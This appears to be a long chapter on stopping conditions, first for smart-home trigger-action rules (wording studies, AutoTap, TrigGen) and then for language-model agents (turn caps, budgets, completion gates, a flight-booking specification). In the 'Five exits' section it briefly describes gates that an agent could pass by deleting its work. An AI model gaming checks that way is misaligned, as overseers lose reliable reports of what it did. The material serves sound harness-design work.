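In their first study, Zancanaro and colleagues tested whether different conjunctions help people predict what a rule will do. The 30 participants were students in Trento with no programming experience. Each worked through three scenarios with rules that began with IF, and three with rules that used WHEN for events and WHILE for states. Here is one rule in both forms, slightly reworded:

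```
IF the rain stops AND someone is in THEN open the windows
WHEN the rain stops WHILE someone is in THEN open the windows
```

For each scenario, participants chose one of four descriptions of what the system would do. They were right 64% of the time with IF and 79% of the time with WHEN and WHILE, a gain of slightly less than half a question per person. Someone who assumed that rules always work would have scored about 67%, slightly more than participants did with IF, because the rules did what their owner wanted in four of the six scenarios.

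The other two scenarios had buggy rules, one with an infinite loop and one with repeated triggering. Each participant saw one of them worded with IF and the other with WHEN and WHILE. Of the 30 participants, 17 predicted the result correctly with WHEN and WHILE, compared with 9 with IF.

The word "while" may help because it suggests something that continues. In one of the repeated-triggering scenarios, a person working in the garage wants a notification if it rains, but the rule sends notifications for as long as the rain lasts. "While it is raining, send a notification" hints at this behavior. The same wording would mislead people on a platform that checks a "while" condition only once. Only two scenarios were buggy, so the advantage may not extend to other kinds of fault.

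The words helped even though participants already knew which parts of a rule were events and which were states. Events, states and actions appeared in different colours under both wordings, and participants could always consult a table listing them all. Few commercial apps offer that much help, so the effect of the words alone could be larger or smaller.

### Explaining that the system keeps checking

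Before the scenarios, all participants read a tutorial. For 15 of them, it explained cyclical evaluation. For the other 15, it said only that a rule acts when all its conditions hold. The explanation made the most difference when the rules were buggy:

| Correct predictions for the buggy scenario | Cycle explained | Cycle not explained |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with IF | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Rules with WHEN and WHILE | 10 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

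Zancanaro and colleagues report that the difference in the first row is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 0.11 for the same counts, above that threshold. Over all the scenarios, the group that learned about the cycle scored 76% and the other group 68%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

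The explanation may also have confused some people. A quiz after the tutorial asked what happens if one of a rule's conditions is not met. Four people got this wrong, all from the group that had read about the cycle. Their tutorial focused on repetition, so they had to infer what happens when a condition is not met.

Participants' confidence barely changed with their accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 82% depending on the wording and the tutorial, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.1 on a five-point scale. These averages cover all the scenarios, so they don't show how sure people were of their wrong answers. They do suggest that designers can't count on users who mispredict the agent to feel confused and look for help.

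In a second study, 14 people talked through the same scenarios without having read the tutorial. Those who saw WHEN and WHILE generally explained events and states better, but some still struggled. One could not see how "it's raining" differed from "it starts raining", reasoning that a sensor detects water in both cases. Mentioning sensors seemed to confuse people more than it helped.

### The word people prefer can mislead them

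"When" seems the natural word for an event, and people like it. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) tested whether people also understand it, with 85 Italian speakers who had no programming training. *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025) gives the detailed results.

Participants first chose between pairs of rules that differed only in whether they used "when" or "if". They preferred "when" in 63% of choices with a plain verb ("it rains") and in 75% with a verb that marks the beginning ("it starts to rain"). They then read rules with the plain verb and said whether the condition described something momentary or lasting. Guessing would give 50%.

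| Conjunction | Intended meaning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as | Event | 94% |
| If | Event | 64% |
| When | Event | 43% |
| While | State | 95% |
| As long as | State | 93% |
| If | State | 50% |

People's predictions for rules with "when" were less accurate than guessing, because people more often took "when it rains" to mean the whole time it is raining. They did so even though the rules called for immediate action, as in "when it rains, close the window immediately".

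This result conflicts less with the earlier success of WHEN and WHILE than it seems to. The rules in that earlier experiment said "when it starts raining", so the verb "starts" already identified the event. Andrao and colleagues did not ask people to classify rules with "starts", so "when" may be harmless in such rules. The two experiments also measured different things, and a person can correctly say that "while it is raining" describes something lasting but still be wrong about how many notifications will arrive.

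A rule editor can therefore reasonably use "as soon as it starts to rain" for an event and "while it is raining" for a state, and avoid "if it rains" and "when it rains". The evidence for the conjunctions is fairly good, at least in Italian. The evidence for the verbs is weaker because it comes mainly from people's preferences. Other languages would need their own tests.

None of these words makes an action end, and "as long as" can create a false expectation that it will. In a smaller interview study that Andrao also describes, one participant read a rule about a barking dog and said they would turn off noise cancellation as soon as the barking finished. That expectation is right on a platform that reverses the action when the state ends, but on other platforms the noise cancellation would stay on, and the wording would have caused a late stop. Using "as long as" only for actions that the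 platform ends seems safer, though nobody has tested this.

### Editors that keep events and states apart

An editor can also separate events from states by offering them in different places. In *SENSATION*, Desolda, Greco and colleagues (2021) built an editor with three slots: DO for the action, WHEN for a single event, and WHILE for any states. Each slot lists only the items that belong in it, so a user cannot put "the door is open" in the WHEN slot, where "the door opens" belongs.

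Thirty-eight students wrote rules for the same four tasks in both the newer editor and EFESTO-5W, an earlier editor that does not make the distinction explicit. They earned 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a partly correct one and 0 for a failure.

| Task | SENSATION | EFESTO-5W |
|---|---|---|
| Record whoever rings the doorbell | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Keep rain out when nobody is home | 0.70 | 0.34 |
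| Have no windows open while the alarm is on | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Open the door as the owner approaches | 1.05 | 0.66 |

The new editor helped with the rain and door tasks, which combine an event with a state, but scores were still low. On the rain task, participants earned about a third of the available points even with the new editor, although they had some programming experience, which they rated at nearly 5 out of 10.

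In the alarm task, the two editors had almost equal average scores but different patterns of success. With SENSATION, 23 people succeeded completely and 15 failed. With EFESTO-5W, only 9 succeeded completely, but 27 were partly right, usually because they treated the alarm as an event or as a state when the task needed both. Many participants also found the task ambiguous, so its results are weak evidence about either editor.

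The experiment tested whether people could write a rule but did not ask them to predict what the rule would do. If a rule lacks an instruction to undo its action, such as switching the heater off when its owner leaves, sorting triggers into slots does not add one.

### Simulating a rule before saving it

EUDebug, Corno and colleagues' tool for simulating rules one step at a time, checks each new rule against the existing ones and warns of possible problems. The user can then open the simulation, edit the rule or save it anyway. Fifteen students without programming experience used it to enter 12 rules, which produced five problems: two contradictions, two duplicated actions and one loop.

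The loop sent a new photo from a phone to Dropbox, then to Facebook, then back to the phone. Three people saved the last rule despite the warning, and one of them was sure the problem would never occur. The other 12 discarded the rule, but three of them gave a wrong explanation, typically that Facebook would receive the photo twice. These three made the right decision but expected the activity to stop after two posts, when it would never have stopped.

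Corno and colleagues report that four of the eight people who saw only the warning about the loop explained it correctly (50%), compared with five of the seven who also opened the simulation (71%). With groups this small, one person's answer moves either percentage by more than 12 points. The study had no control group, and participants chose whether to open the simulation, so those who opened it may have understood more because they were more curious.

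Participants' comments are a better reason to think simulation is useful. Several said it reminded them of a rule they had entered earlier in the session. In a real home, users may have written the other rule in a loop months ago, so they may have forgotten it.

### Fixing a rule without understanding it

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues studied how people notice a fault, find its cause and fix it. Thirty participants each worked on five faulty sets of rules in a simulated house. Ten had only an ordinary rule editor. Another ten marked on a timeline of past events what should or should not have happened, and software proposed changes to the rules. For the last ten, the software used participants' manual corrections to work out when the errors had occurred.

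Two of the tasks involved late stops, in which a garage door or an entrance gate sometimes stayed open because no rule closed it. With the ordinary editor, at most two of the ten participants completely fixed any task except the one that only needed a different time of day. Seven participants, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that would keep checking a sensor, which the rule language did not offer. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting anything would have been enough.

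The group with the timeline did significantly better than the editor group on three tasks, including both open-door tasks. They took about 11 minutes per task, compared with 5 for the editor group. The software that relied on manual corrections never proposed a right answer for the gate, because the residents had been asleep while the gate was open.

A tutorial had taught everyone that IF introduces an event and WHILE a condition, but participants with the ordinary editor still misread these words in 21 of 50 sessions, and none of the 21 ended in a full fix. One person wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11 p.m. "WHILE the gate is closed" and believed the system would also close the gate. Participants with the two tools misread the words in 43 sessions, but 26 of those still ended with the right rule. The tools therefore let people repair a rule they didn't understand, and they may be just as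 wrong about the next rule they write.

The tools also offered a display of what would have happened in the past under each proposed rule. Participants looked at it in only 9 of 100 sessions, although the researchers had shown them how to use it. In EUDebug, participants opened the simulation for 28 of 75 problems. They may have used it more often because it came with a specific warning and showed only the rules involved, whereas the other display covered every device that might be relevant. Whatever the reason, designers should not put vital information about stopping where users have to look for it.

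### What an agent's screen could show

A household rule can be simulated in advance because the same events always lead to the same actions. A language-model agent's run can't, so its screen has to help the user predict the ending while the run is under way. Suppose an agent is tidying a mailbox. Its screen might read:

```
Ends when the model judges the mailbox tidy, or after 40 turns.
Turns used: 12.
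Stop prevents new deletions. The current batch of 50 will finish.
```

The three lines show the next stopping condition, a running count and the result of a stop. Yan's design requirements include all three, but they are still untested with users.

The first line has to name two endings because many agents have two. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 widely used frameworks decide whether to continue. Some look for a set phrase in the model's text, others wait for the model to call a finishing tool, and several combine the model's decision with a limit. MetaGPT, for example, loops "until the role thinks it is time to stop" but also caps the number of iterations. If the screen showed only the cap, users could easily mistake the cap for the expected ending.

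A running count carries the same risk. "Turn 12 of 40" means that the run can last at most 28 more turns, but it may end on the next one. In the tests in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after using about 21% of their budget. Agents tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not it was an improvement. A bar showing about four-fifths of the budget unused would have suggested a long wait just as the run was about to end.

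Failure counts can also mislead users. A user who sees "5 useless searches" may expect the agent to stop soon, but the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* did not stop on such a count. They did leave the failing tool when a program disabled it after five useless results. The screen should therefore show a failure count as a stopping condition only if the harness enforces it.

Showing the time remaining would be more convenient than any of these, but it is hard to estimate accurately. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model forecast how long an agent would take. The forecasts were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the time, so the researchers measured elapsed time instead.

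Interviews with 12 people who used agents daily at a large technology company showed that users couldn't predict how long a run would take. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The same person often missed when a run finished, even while watching for it. People who left the page got absorbed in something else, and people who stayed often couldn't follow the agent's account of its reasoning.

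Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the agent's work and lists decisions that the user never specified, but it can't change anything itself. Sixteen people used an agent with and without it:

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the user left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
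| Median rating of mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 5 |

Participants said they noticed the agent finishing because they were still on the page. Six spotted an unwanted decision while the run was still going, and one used such a warning to interrupt the agent. Keeping users on the page can therefore help them stop a run in time, but the study did not measure whether they got better at predicting when it would end. Half of the waits were shorter than about 75 seconds, so the study also provides little evidence about agents that run overnight, when the user is asleep and a side chat can't hold their attention.

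Designers may be inclined to show end users less than they would want to see themselves. Participants in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), who were building prototype agents, thought end users might want only the names of actions and no plans. The participants wanted more detail for themselves, and most of them pressed Stop or Pause at some point while watching their agent run. They were guessing about end users, and a design based on that guess could leave out the stopping condition.

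The last line of the example, which describes the result of a stop, is the hardest to get right because the harness may lack information about work that another service has already accepted. When it does, the screen should show users that this information is missing.

### A test that a designer can run

A designer can find out whether a screen works by asking people to predict the end state of a run and then checking the logs. The procedure has four steps:

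1. **Choose runs with different endings.** Some should end when most people would expect, some later and some earlier. If every run went on too long, a suspicious user could score well by always predicting trouble.
2. **Ask before revealing the result.** Show the user the task and the screen partway through the run. Ask when the last action will happen, what will have changed by then and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how sure they are. "Will any invoices arrive after 10:05?" is a better question than "Will the agent have stopped?", because "stopped" has several meanings.
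3. **Take the truth from the logs.** Use the records of the service that the agent acts on, such as the mail server, and keep recording after the screen reports a stop. The harness's own report may be wrong, as Crewroom's was.
4. **Score each kind of error separately.** Count late-stop errors and early-stop errors apart, measuring each stop against that user's prediction.

Since an agent's runs vary, all participants should judge the same recorded runs, with several recordings of each task in case one is unusual.

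Suppose an agent deletes its last message in minute 9, and the designer counts a prediction as correct if it is within one minute.

| User | Predicted last deletion | Actual minus predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Minute 6 | +3 | Late-stop error |
| Ben | Minute 9 | 0 | Correct |
| Carla | Minute 12 | −3 | Early-stop error |

The average difference is zero, which would suggest perfect predictions even though two of the three users were wrong. Ana might start using the mailbox while the agent was still deleting from it, and Carla would wait three minutes unnecessarily.

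Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the designer compares two screens. Screen A shows only "Working". Screen B shows "Turn 12 of 40" and updates the count during the run. Ten people see each screen and make six predictions each, for a total of 60 predictions per screen.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 33 | 42 |
| Late-stop errors | 21 | 6 |
| Early-stop errors | 6 | 12 |
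| Average confidence when correct | 70 | 80 |
| Average confidence in late-stop errors | 65 | 60 |
| Average confidence in early-stop errors | 60 | 85 |

Screen B raises the share of correct predictions from 55% to 70%, but it also doubles the early-stop errors, and the people who make those errors are more confident than those who predict correctly. They probably read the limit of 40 turns as a forecast. Screen B may still be the better choice for an agent that spends money, because late stops cost more. For an agent that is supposed to keep watching for a landlord's message, it could be worse than telling users nothing. A designer could add "may finish sooner" and repeat the test with new participants.

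The comparison should use each person's total, because six predictions from the same person are not independent. With ten people per screen, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance. Testing the same people again some weeks later would also be worthwhile, since an insight can fade, as Bill's did about his thermostat. None of the experiments on wording tested whether participants still understood the rules after the session ended.

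## Writing and checking a stopping condition

A screen can show a stopping condition only if someone has written one. A trigger-action rule usually specifies what to do at one moment, but not what should be true afterwards. Users can instead state what must be true and let software work out the actions.

### Stating what must hold

Someone who wants the window closed in wet weather might write "if it starts to rain, close the window". That rule acts once, when the rain starts, so if a resident opens the window ten minutes later, it stays open in the rain. The statement "the window should always be closed while it is raining" covers both the start of the rain and the later opening.

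Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, uses this example to introduce AutoTap, a program that turns such statements, called properties, into trigger-action rules. To learn which properties people want, the researchers asked 71 owners of smart devices to write ten each. Nearly all the answers fitted seven templates, which users of AutoTap fill in from drop-down menus:

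| Template | What a participant wanted |
|---|---|
| [state] should always/never be active | The refrigerator is always on |
| [event] should never happen | The thermostat never goes above 75 °F |
| [state] should always/never be active for more than [time] | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds |
| [states] should always/never occur together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run together |
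| [state] should always/never be active while [state] | The stove is off if no one is home |
| [event] should only/never happen when [state] | The window never opens while the air conditioning is on |
| [event] should always/never happen within [time] after [event] | The door locks after I come in |

The owner of the heater that ran for thirteen hours could have chosen "heater on should never be active while nobody is home", which would have replaced the missing instruction to turn the heater off.

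### "Always" and "until"

AutoTap translates each property into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. Here is one formula for "always" and one for "until", slightly simplified:

```
always:  G(raining → window closed)
until:   G(light on → (light on W on for 30 seconds))
```

*G* means "at every moment from now on", and the arrow means "if this, then that". *W* is a weak "until", so *p W q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does. The second formula requires the light, once on, to stay on until it has been on for 30 seconds.

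That formula requires nothing after 30 seconds, so a light that stays on all night satisfies it. In ordinary English, "on until 30 seconds have passed" suggests that the light then goes off. A user who wants the light to go off needs a different property, "light on should never be active for more than 30 seconds".

AutoTap accepts only safety properties, which are requirements whose violation can be detected at a definite moment. "The heater is never on for more than four hours" qualifies because any violation can be detected once the heater has run past four hours. "The heater will go off eventually" does not qualify, since however long the heater has run, it might still go off later. Adding a time limit to a stopping condition therefore lets software check it.

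### How AutoTap builds and repairs rules

For the window, the method works like this:

1. AutoTap maps every combination of weather and window, and the events that lead from one to another.
2. It finds each event that leads from an allowed combination to the forbidden one, an open window in the rain. There are two: rain starts while the window is open, and the window opens while it is raining.
3. For each of these events, it adds a rule that leaves the forbidden combination at once. No device can stop the rain, so both rules close the window.

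```
IF it starts raining WHILE the window is open THEN close the window
IF the window opens WHILE it is raining THEN close the window
```

If an existing rule causes the forbidden step, for example by opening the window every morning, AutoTap narrows that rule so that it doesn't fire in the rain. It doesn't change permitted behaviour, so the window can still open on dry days.

AutoTap produced working rules for 157 of the 158 sets of correct properties written by participants in a second study. The exception required an oven door to close and lock at the same moment, and AutoTap can add only one action per event. It also repaired 23 of 25 rule sets that the researchers had deliberately damaged. It failed where a rule responded to a temperature above 80 °F by setting the thermostat to 81 °F, because the rule kept triggering itself.

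The "always" condition does not hold strictly here, because the window opens in the rain before the new rule closes it. AutoTap accepts this brief violation. A few seconds of rain do little harm, but an agent that handled purchases this way could buy a second ticket and then try to cancel it, so actions that are hard to undo need a check before they happen.

### Properties against ordinary rules

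In the second study, 78 people each worked on 7 of 14 tasks, using either AutoTap's templates or an ordinary rule editor. Those using the templates had a higher share of correct answers on all 14 tasks. The difference was statistically significant on five, most of which needed several rules.

In one task, a robot vacuum got stuck on the drawstring of open curtains. Someone writing rules to prevent this has to cover both the vacuum starting while the curtains are open and the curtains opening while the vacuum runs. Fewer than 5% of people using the rule editor wrote both rules, while over 55% of those using templates wrote a correct property. In tasks where one rule was enough, the two groups often did about equally well.

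The comparison favours AutoTap somewhat, because the researchers based the tasks on properties people had asked for. People also rated the templates slightly less usable than the rule editor (63.2 against 70.4 on a standard scale), though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Choosing the wrong template can also cause new problems. Some participants chose "the curtain is open and the vacuum is on should always occur together", which would start the vacuum whenever someone opened the curtains.

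### Looking for missing triggers

AutoTap needs the user to state a property, but TrigGen, which Nandi and Ernst built to work out triggers from a rule's actions, needs only the rule. It lists the devices whose state the action part reads, drops those that could not affect the result, and compares the rest with the triggers the user wrote.

Nandi and Ernst ran their tool on 96 rules by users of openHAB, an open-source home automation platform. In 77 of them (80%), the user had written too few triggers. One rule was supposed to switch on Christmas lights when the residents were home and awake, but it fired only when they woke up, so the lights stayed off if they came home in the evening.

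The 80% figure is a share of rules, and the share of owners who would be surprised may be lower. Nandi and Ernst checked the missing triggers by hand but did not ask the owners, and an owner might want Christmas lights only in the morning. TrigGen also assumes that a rule's action is correct. It would pass the rule that turned off the porch light at 11 p.m. while its owner was out, because that rule's action doesn't check who is home.

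### What 447 users could write, and what they objected to

The survey by McCall and colleagues gives a less encouraging picture of templates than the AutoTap study. In one part, 174 smart-home users filled in templates from AutoTap and a similar tool for three goals. Success depended heavily on the template:

| Goal | Most successful template | Least successful template |
|---|---|---|
| Windows closed when it rains | "I always/never want …": 98% | "… and … should always/never occur together": 37% |
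| Room below 73 °F at night | "… should always/never be active": 62% | "Whenever … make sure that …": 0% |
| Dryer off until after 5 p.m. | "… should always/never be active while …": 75% | "… should always/never happen within … after …": 12% |

Participants tended to like the "whenever" template, although nobody used it correctly for the temperature. They also seemed to read "always occur together" as "if the first, then the second", when it means that neither may occur without the other. The same mistake would have started the robot vacuum. A tool can reduce such errors by offering only the templates that suit the goal, or by showing what a completed template would do in a few situations.

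The other 273 participants judged patterns that checking tools treat as faults. Only 31% said they would always want to avoid loops, and for every pattern at least 49% said they would "rarely" or "sometimes" want it at home. Some may have had a good use in mind, and others may not have understood the pattern. In the first of two tests, 81% picked out the program with a loop and 30% found the one with a missing partner rule, such as an "on" without an "off". In the second, 47% and 46% did.

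An automatic warning therefore shouldn't assume that the user has made a mistake, or that naming the pattern will explain it. McCall and colleagues also tested what helps people add a missing rule. When participants learned the situation in which the rule was needed, 73% succeeded on one task and 50% on another. When they learned only that a rule was missing, 62% and 19% succeeded. A full history of events helped no more than that, with 57% and 20% succeeding.

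For the heater, the warning "If you leave while the heater is on, nothing will turn it off" would be much more useful than "Unpaired rule detected". The user could then choose to add a rule to turn it off or leave things as they are. Since users tire of prompts, the platform should save their answer and keep false alarms rare. Of the 18 warnings that TrigGen gave about conflicting rules, 7 were false.

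### Five exits for an agent

AutoTap can map every combination of window state and weather, but nobody can do that for an agent with a browser and an email account. The agent's harness therefore has to check for several possible endings while the agent runs.

| Exit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checked goal | Finished work, and a model that wrongly declares itself finished | Bad work that passes a weak check |
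| Turn cap | Any run that takes too many turns | Harm done within a few turns |
| Budget | Expensive calls, including many at once | Cheap but harmful actions |
| No progress | Repeated attempts that change nothing | Slow drift, and steps that only look different |
| Fatal error | Faults that no retry can fix | Failures with no error message |

**A checked goal** needs a check that the agent can't influence. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the documentation for a harness DeepSeek published in August 2026 describes completion as "worker self-declaration". The paper proposes a gate, a separate program that the agent can't edit, which examines the work and ignores the agent's account of it.

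Gates can be wrong too. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gates in their own catalogue that passed when there was nothing to check, so an agent could pass them by deleting its work. All 47 had passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations but searched only for the kinds it could recognize, so it missed an invented case from an unfamiliar series. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 defective results in the original test but wrongly accepted 23.3% of defective results of a new kind.

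**A turn cap** has to cover the whole job, a requirement that Hou and colleagues call bound coverage. If a later step can send work back to an earlier one, Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a separate allowance for each step isn't enough, because two steps can keep renewing each other's attempts. With a shared allowance of *R* returns, the most attempts possible is

(*R* + 1) × the attempts allowed in one pass.

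If searching may take three attempts and booking two, and the job allows two returns to searching, the agent can make three passes of up to five attempts each, or at most 15 attempts.

**A budget** seldom ends a run that already has a turn cap. Kumar (2026) found in *TurnCost* that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost, on a logarithmic scale, across 600 coding-agent runs. In *CodeClash* (2025), a coding benchmark with limits of 30 turns and $1 per round, agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns. A budget is still worth having for the rare run that makes thousands of calls at once. Bhardwaj and colleagues enforce theirs both during and between attempts, and reserve part of it so that a stopped agent can write a handover. A limit on model calls does not limit what the agent buys, so purchases need their own limit.

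**A no-progress rule** needs a definition of progress. Bi and colleagues define a step loop as two consecutive groups of steps, the second repeating the first without observable progress. Someone still has to judge what counts as a repeat. *ProgramGym* (2026) uses measurements instead, for agents that write tests for existing programs. From the fifth round on, it compares the results with those from three rounds earlier, and ends the work if coverage of the program's core has risen by less than 0.25% and the pass rate on an automatic code check by less than 20%. For an agent waiting for a cheap fare, several days without a change are normal, so a no-progress rule should apply only to its attempts to book.

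**Fatal errors**, such as an expired card, should end the run without another attempt.

The harness should also record which exit ended the run. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) recommends naming the possible end states, such as success, blocked, stalled and exhausted, and never counting an error or a spent budget as success. Of the 50 published agent loops Macedo examined, 74% named their end states. The order of the checks can also affect which exit is recorded. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), the harness checked the cap before the target, so it recorded a run that reached its target in the last round as having hit the cap. Its no-progress and spending limits never ended a run.

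### What a tight cap costs

In *More with Less*, Gao and Peng (2025) measured how much work a turn cap leaves unfinished. They gave three models 100 real programming tasks, first without a cap. They then capped each model at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns it had used, and told it after every step how many turns remained. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the caps were roughly 44, 52 and 64 turns.

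| Cap | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, 0 unfinished | 63 solved, 0 unfinished | 62 solved, 0 unfinished |
| 75th percentile | 71 solved, 3 unfinished | 65 solved, 4 unfinished | 57 solved, 3 unfinished |
| 50th percentile | 63 solved, 11 unfinished | 52 solved, 24 unfinished | 57 solved, 10 unfinished |
| 25th percentile | 60 solved, 16 unfinished | 26 solved, 63 unfinished | 49 solved, 26 unfinished |

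The remaining tasks ended with a wrong solution. The loosest cap cut costs by 24% to 68% and lost few solutions, but under the tightest cap Gemini produced no solution at all on 63 tasks.

The reminders appear to matter a great deal. Gao and Peng calculated that if the loosest cap had simply cut off the original runs, about 25 tasks per model would have been unfinished instead of three or four. The agents evidently worked faster when they knew the limit, and they produced few extra wrong solutions at that cap. Claude had 25 without a cap and 26 with it.

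A one-time extension saved more. Agents that started with the median cap and got extra turns only if they had not produced a solution cost 12% to 24% less than agents given the larger cap from the start, and they solved about as many tasks. If a screen showed only the initial cap, an agent that got the extension would run longer than the user expected, so the screen should show the extended limit too.

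These results come from 2025 models on one kind of task, and the right limit elsewhere may be very different. In *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research work, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls helped, and raising it to 15 added little. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents manipulate 3D scenes, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between 10 and 150 steps, but one type of task barely improved. Designers need to measure how long their own agent's successful runs take before choosing a limit.

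### A specification for booking one flight

The instruction "book when the fare is under $300" led to three bookings on one reading. A fuller version might look like this:

```
Task: one adult ticket, Lisbon to Rome, 12 March 2027.

1. Done:      The airline's records show one confirmed ticket with
              the right name, route and date.
2. May act:   One purchase. At most three payment attempts. After an
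              unclear result, look up the order before trying again.
3. Expires:   1 March 2027, 18:00 Lisbon time.
4. May spend: Less than $300 on the ticket, fees included.
              At most $5 on running the agent.
5. Reverses:  Unpaid reservations. Asks before cancelling a paid ticket.
6. If told    Sends no new payment. Finds out what happened to any
   to stop:   payment already sent.
7. Tells:     The traveller, by text message, why the work ended and
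              what is still open.
8. Prefers:   A convenient departure time.
```

Lines 1 to 7 each prevent a particular fault, and code has to enforce them:

| Line | Fault it prevents | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Done | The agent reports success after the airline declined the card | **Code** that reads the airline's records |
| 2. May act | Repeated triggering: three tickets for $855 | **Code** in the purchase tool |
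| 3. Expires | The agent buys a ticket after the traveller has made other plans | **Code** in the scheduler and the purchase tool |
| 4. May spend | The price rises at checkout, or the agent makes thousands of model calls | **Code**: a payment card with a limit, and a budget in the harness |
| 5. Reverses | A forgotten reservation, or an unwanted cancellation | **Code** that releases reservations and requires approval for cancellations |
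| 6. If told to stop | A residual effect: a payment that goes through after the stop | **Code** for new payments; the airline controls one already sent |
| 7. Tells | An early stop that nobody notices | **Code** that sends the message, even if the model has failed |
| 8. Prefers | None that concerns stopping | The model's judgement |

The model can help with the other lines, for instance by explaining in the text message why it chose a flight. But if lines 1 to 7 are only in the prompt, they are requests that the model may not follow.

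The purchase tool can check most of the limits together, with a property like AutoTap's "[event] should only happen when [state]":

```
G(payment sent → no ticket bought, no other payment pending,
                 price under $300, before expiry, and no stop requested)
```

Before it sends the payment, the tool must check this and record the payment as pending in a single step. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both find that no ticket exists.

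Suppose the agent finds the $290 fare in the second hour and tries to pay. The specification settles what happens when the fare falls to $285 an hour later:

| Result of the $290 payment | At $285 |
|---|---|
| The airline confirms the ticket | Nothing, because the task is done |
| The bank declines the card for a temporary reason | The agent makes its second attempt |
| No reply, but the look-up finds a ticket | Nothing, because the task is done |
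| No reply, and the look-up can't settle it | The agent waits and asks the traveller |

In the last case, the traveller might lose a cheap fare. Someone who would rather risk ending up with two tickets than with none could change line 2, and would at least have chosen that risk in advance.

Macedo offers a tool that helps people write specifications of this kind, but reports no data on whether the specifications improve results. Writing down a limit also doesn't ensure that it is enforced. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own system and paper, they found six cases where they had declared a bound but nothing enforced it.

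A developer can find such gaps by connecting the agent to a simulated airline and trying to break each line. The developer could raise the price to $310 at checkout, lose the reply to a payment, move the clock past the expiry time, or send a stop request while a payment is pending. The check for "done" also needs to be tested on accounts with two tickets, a ticket for the wrong date, and no ticket. A check written as "no ticket has the wrong date" would pass an account with no ticket.
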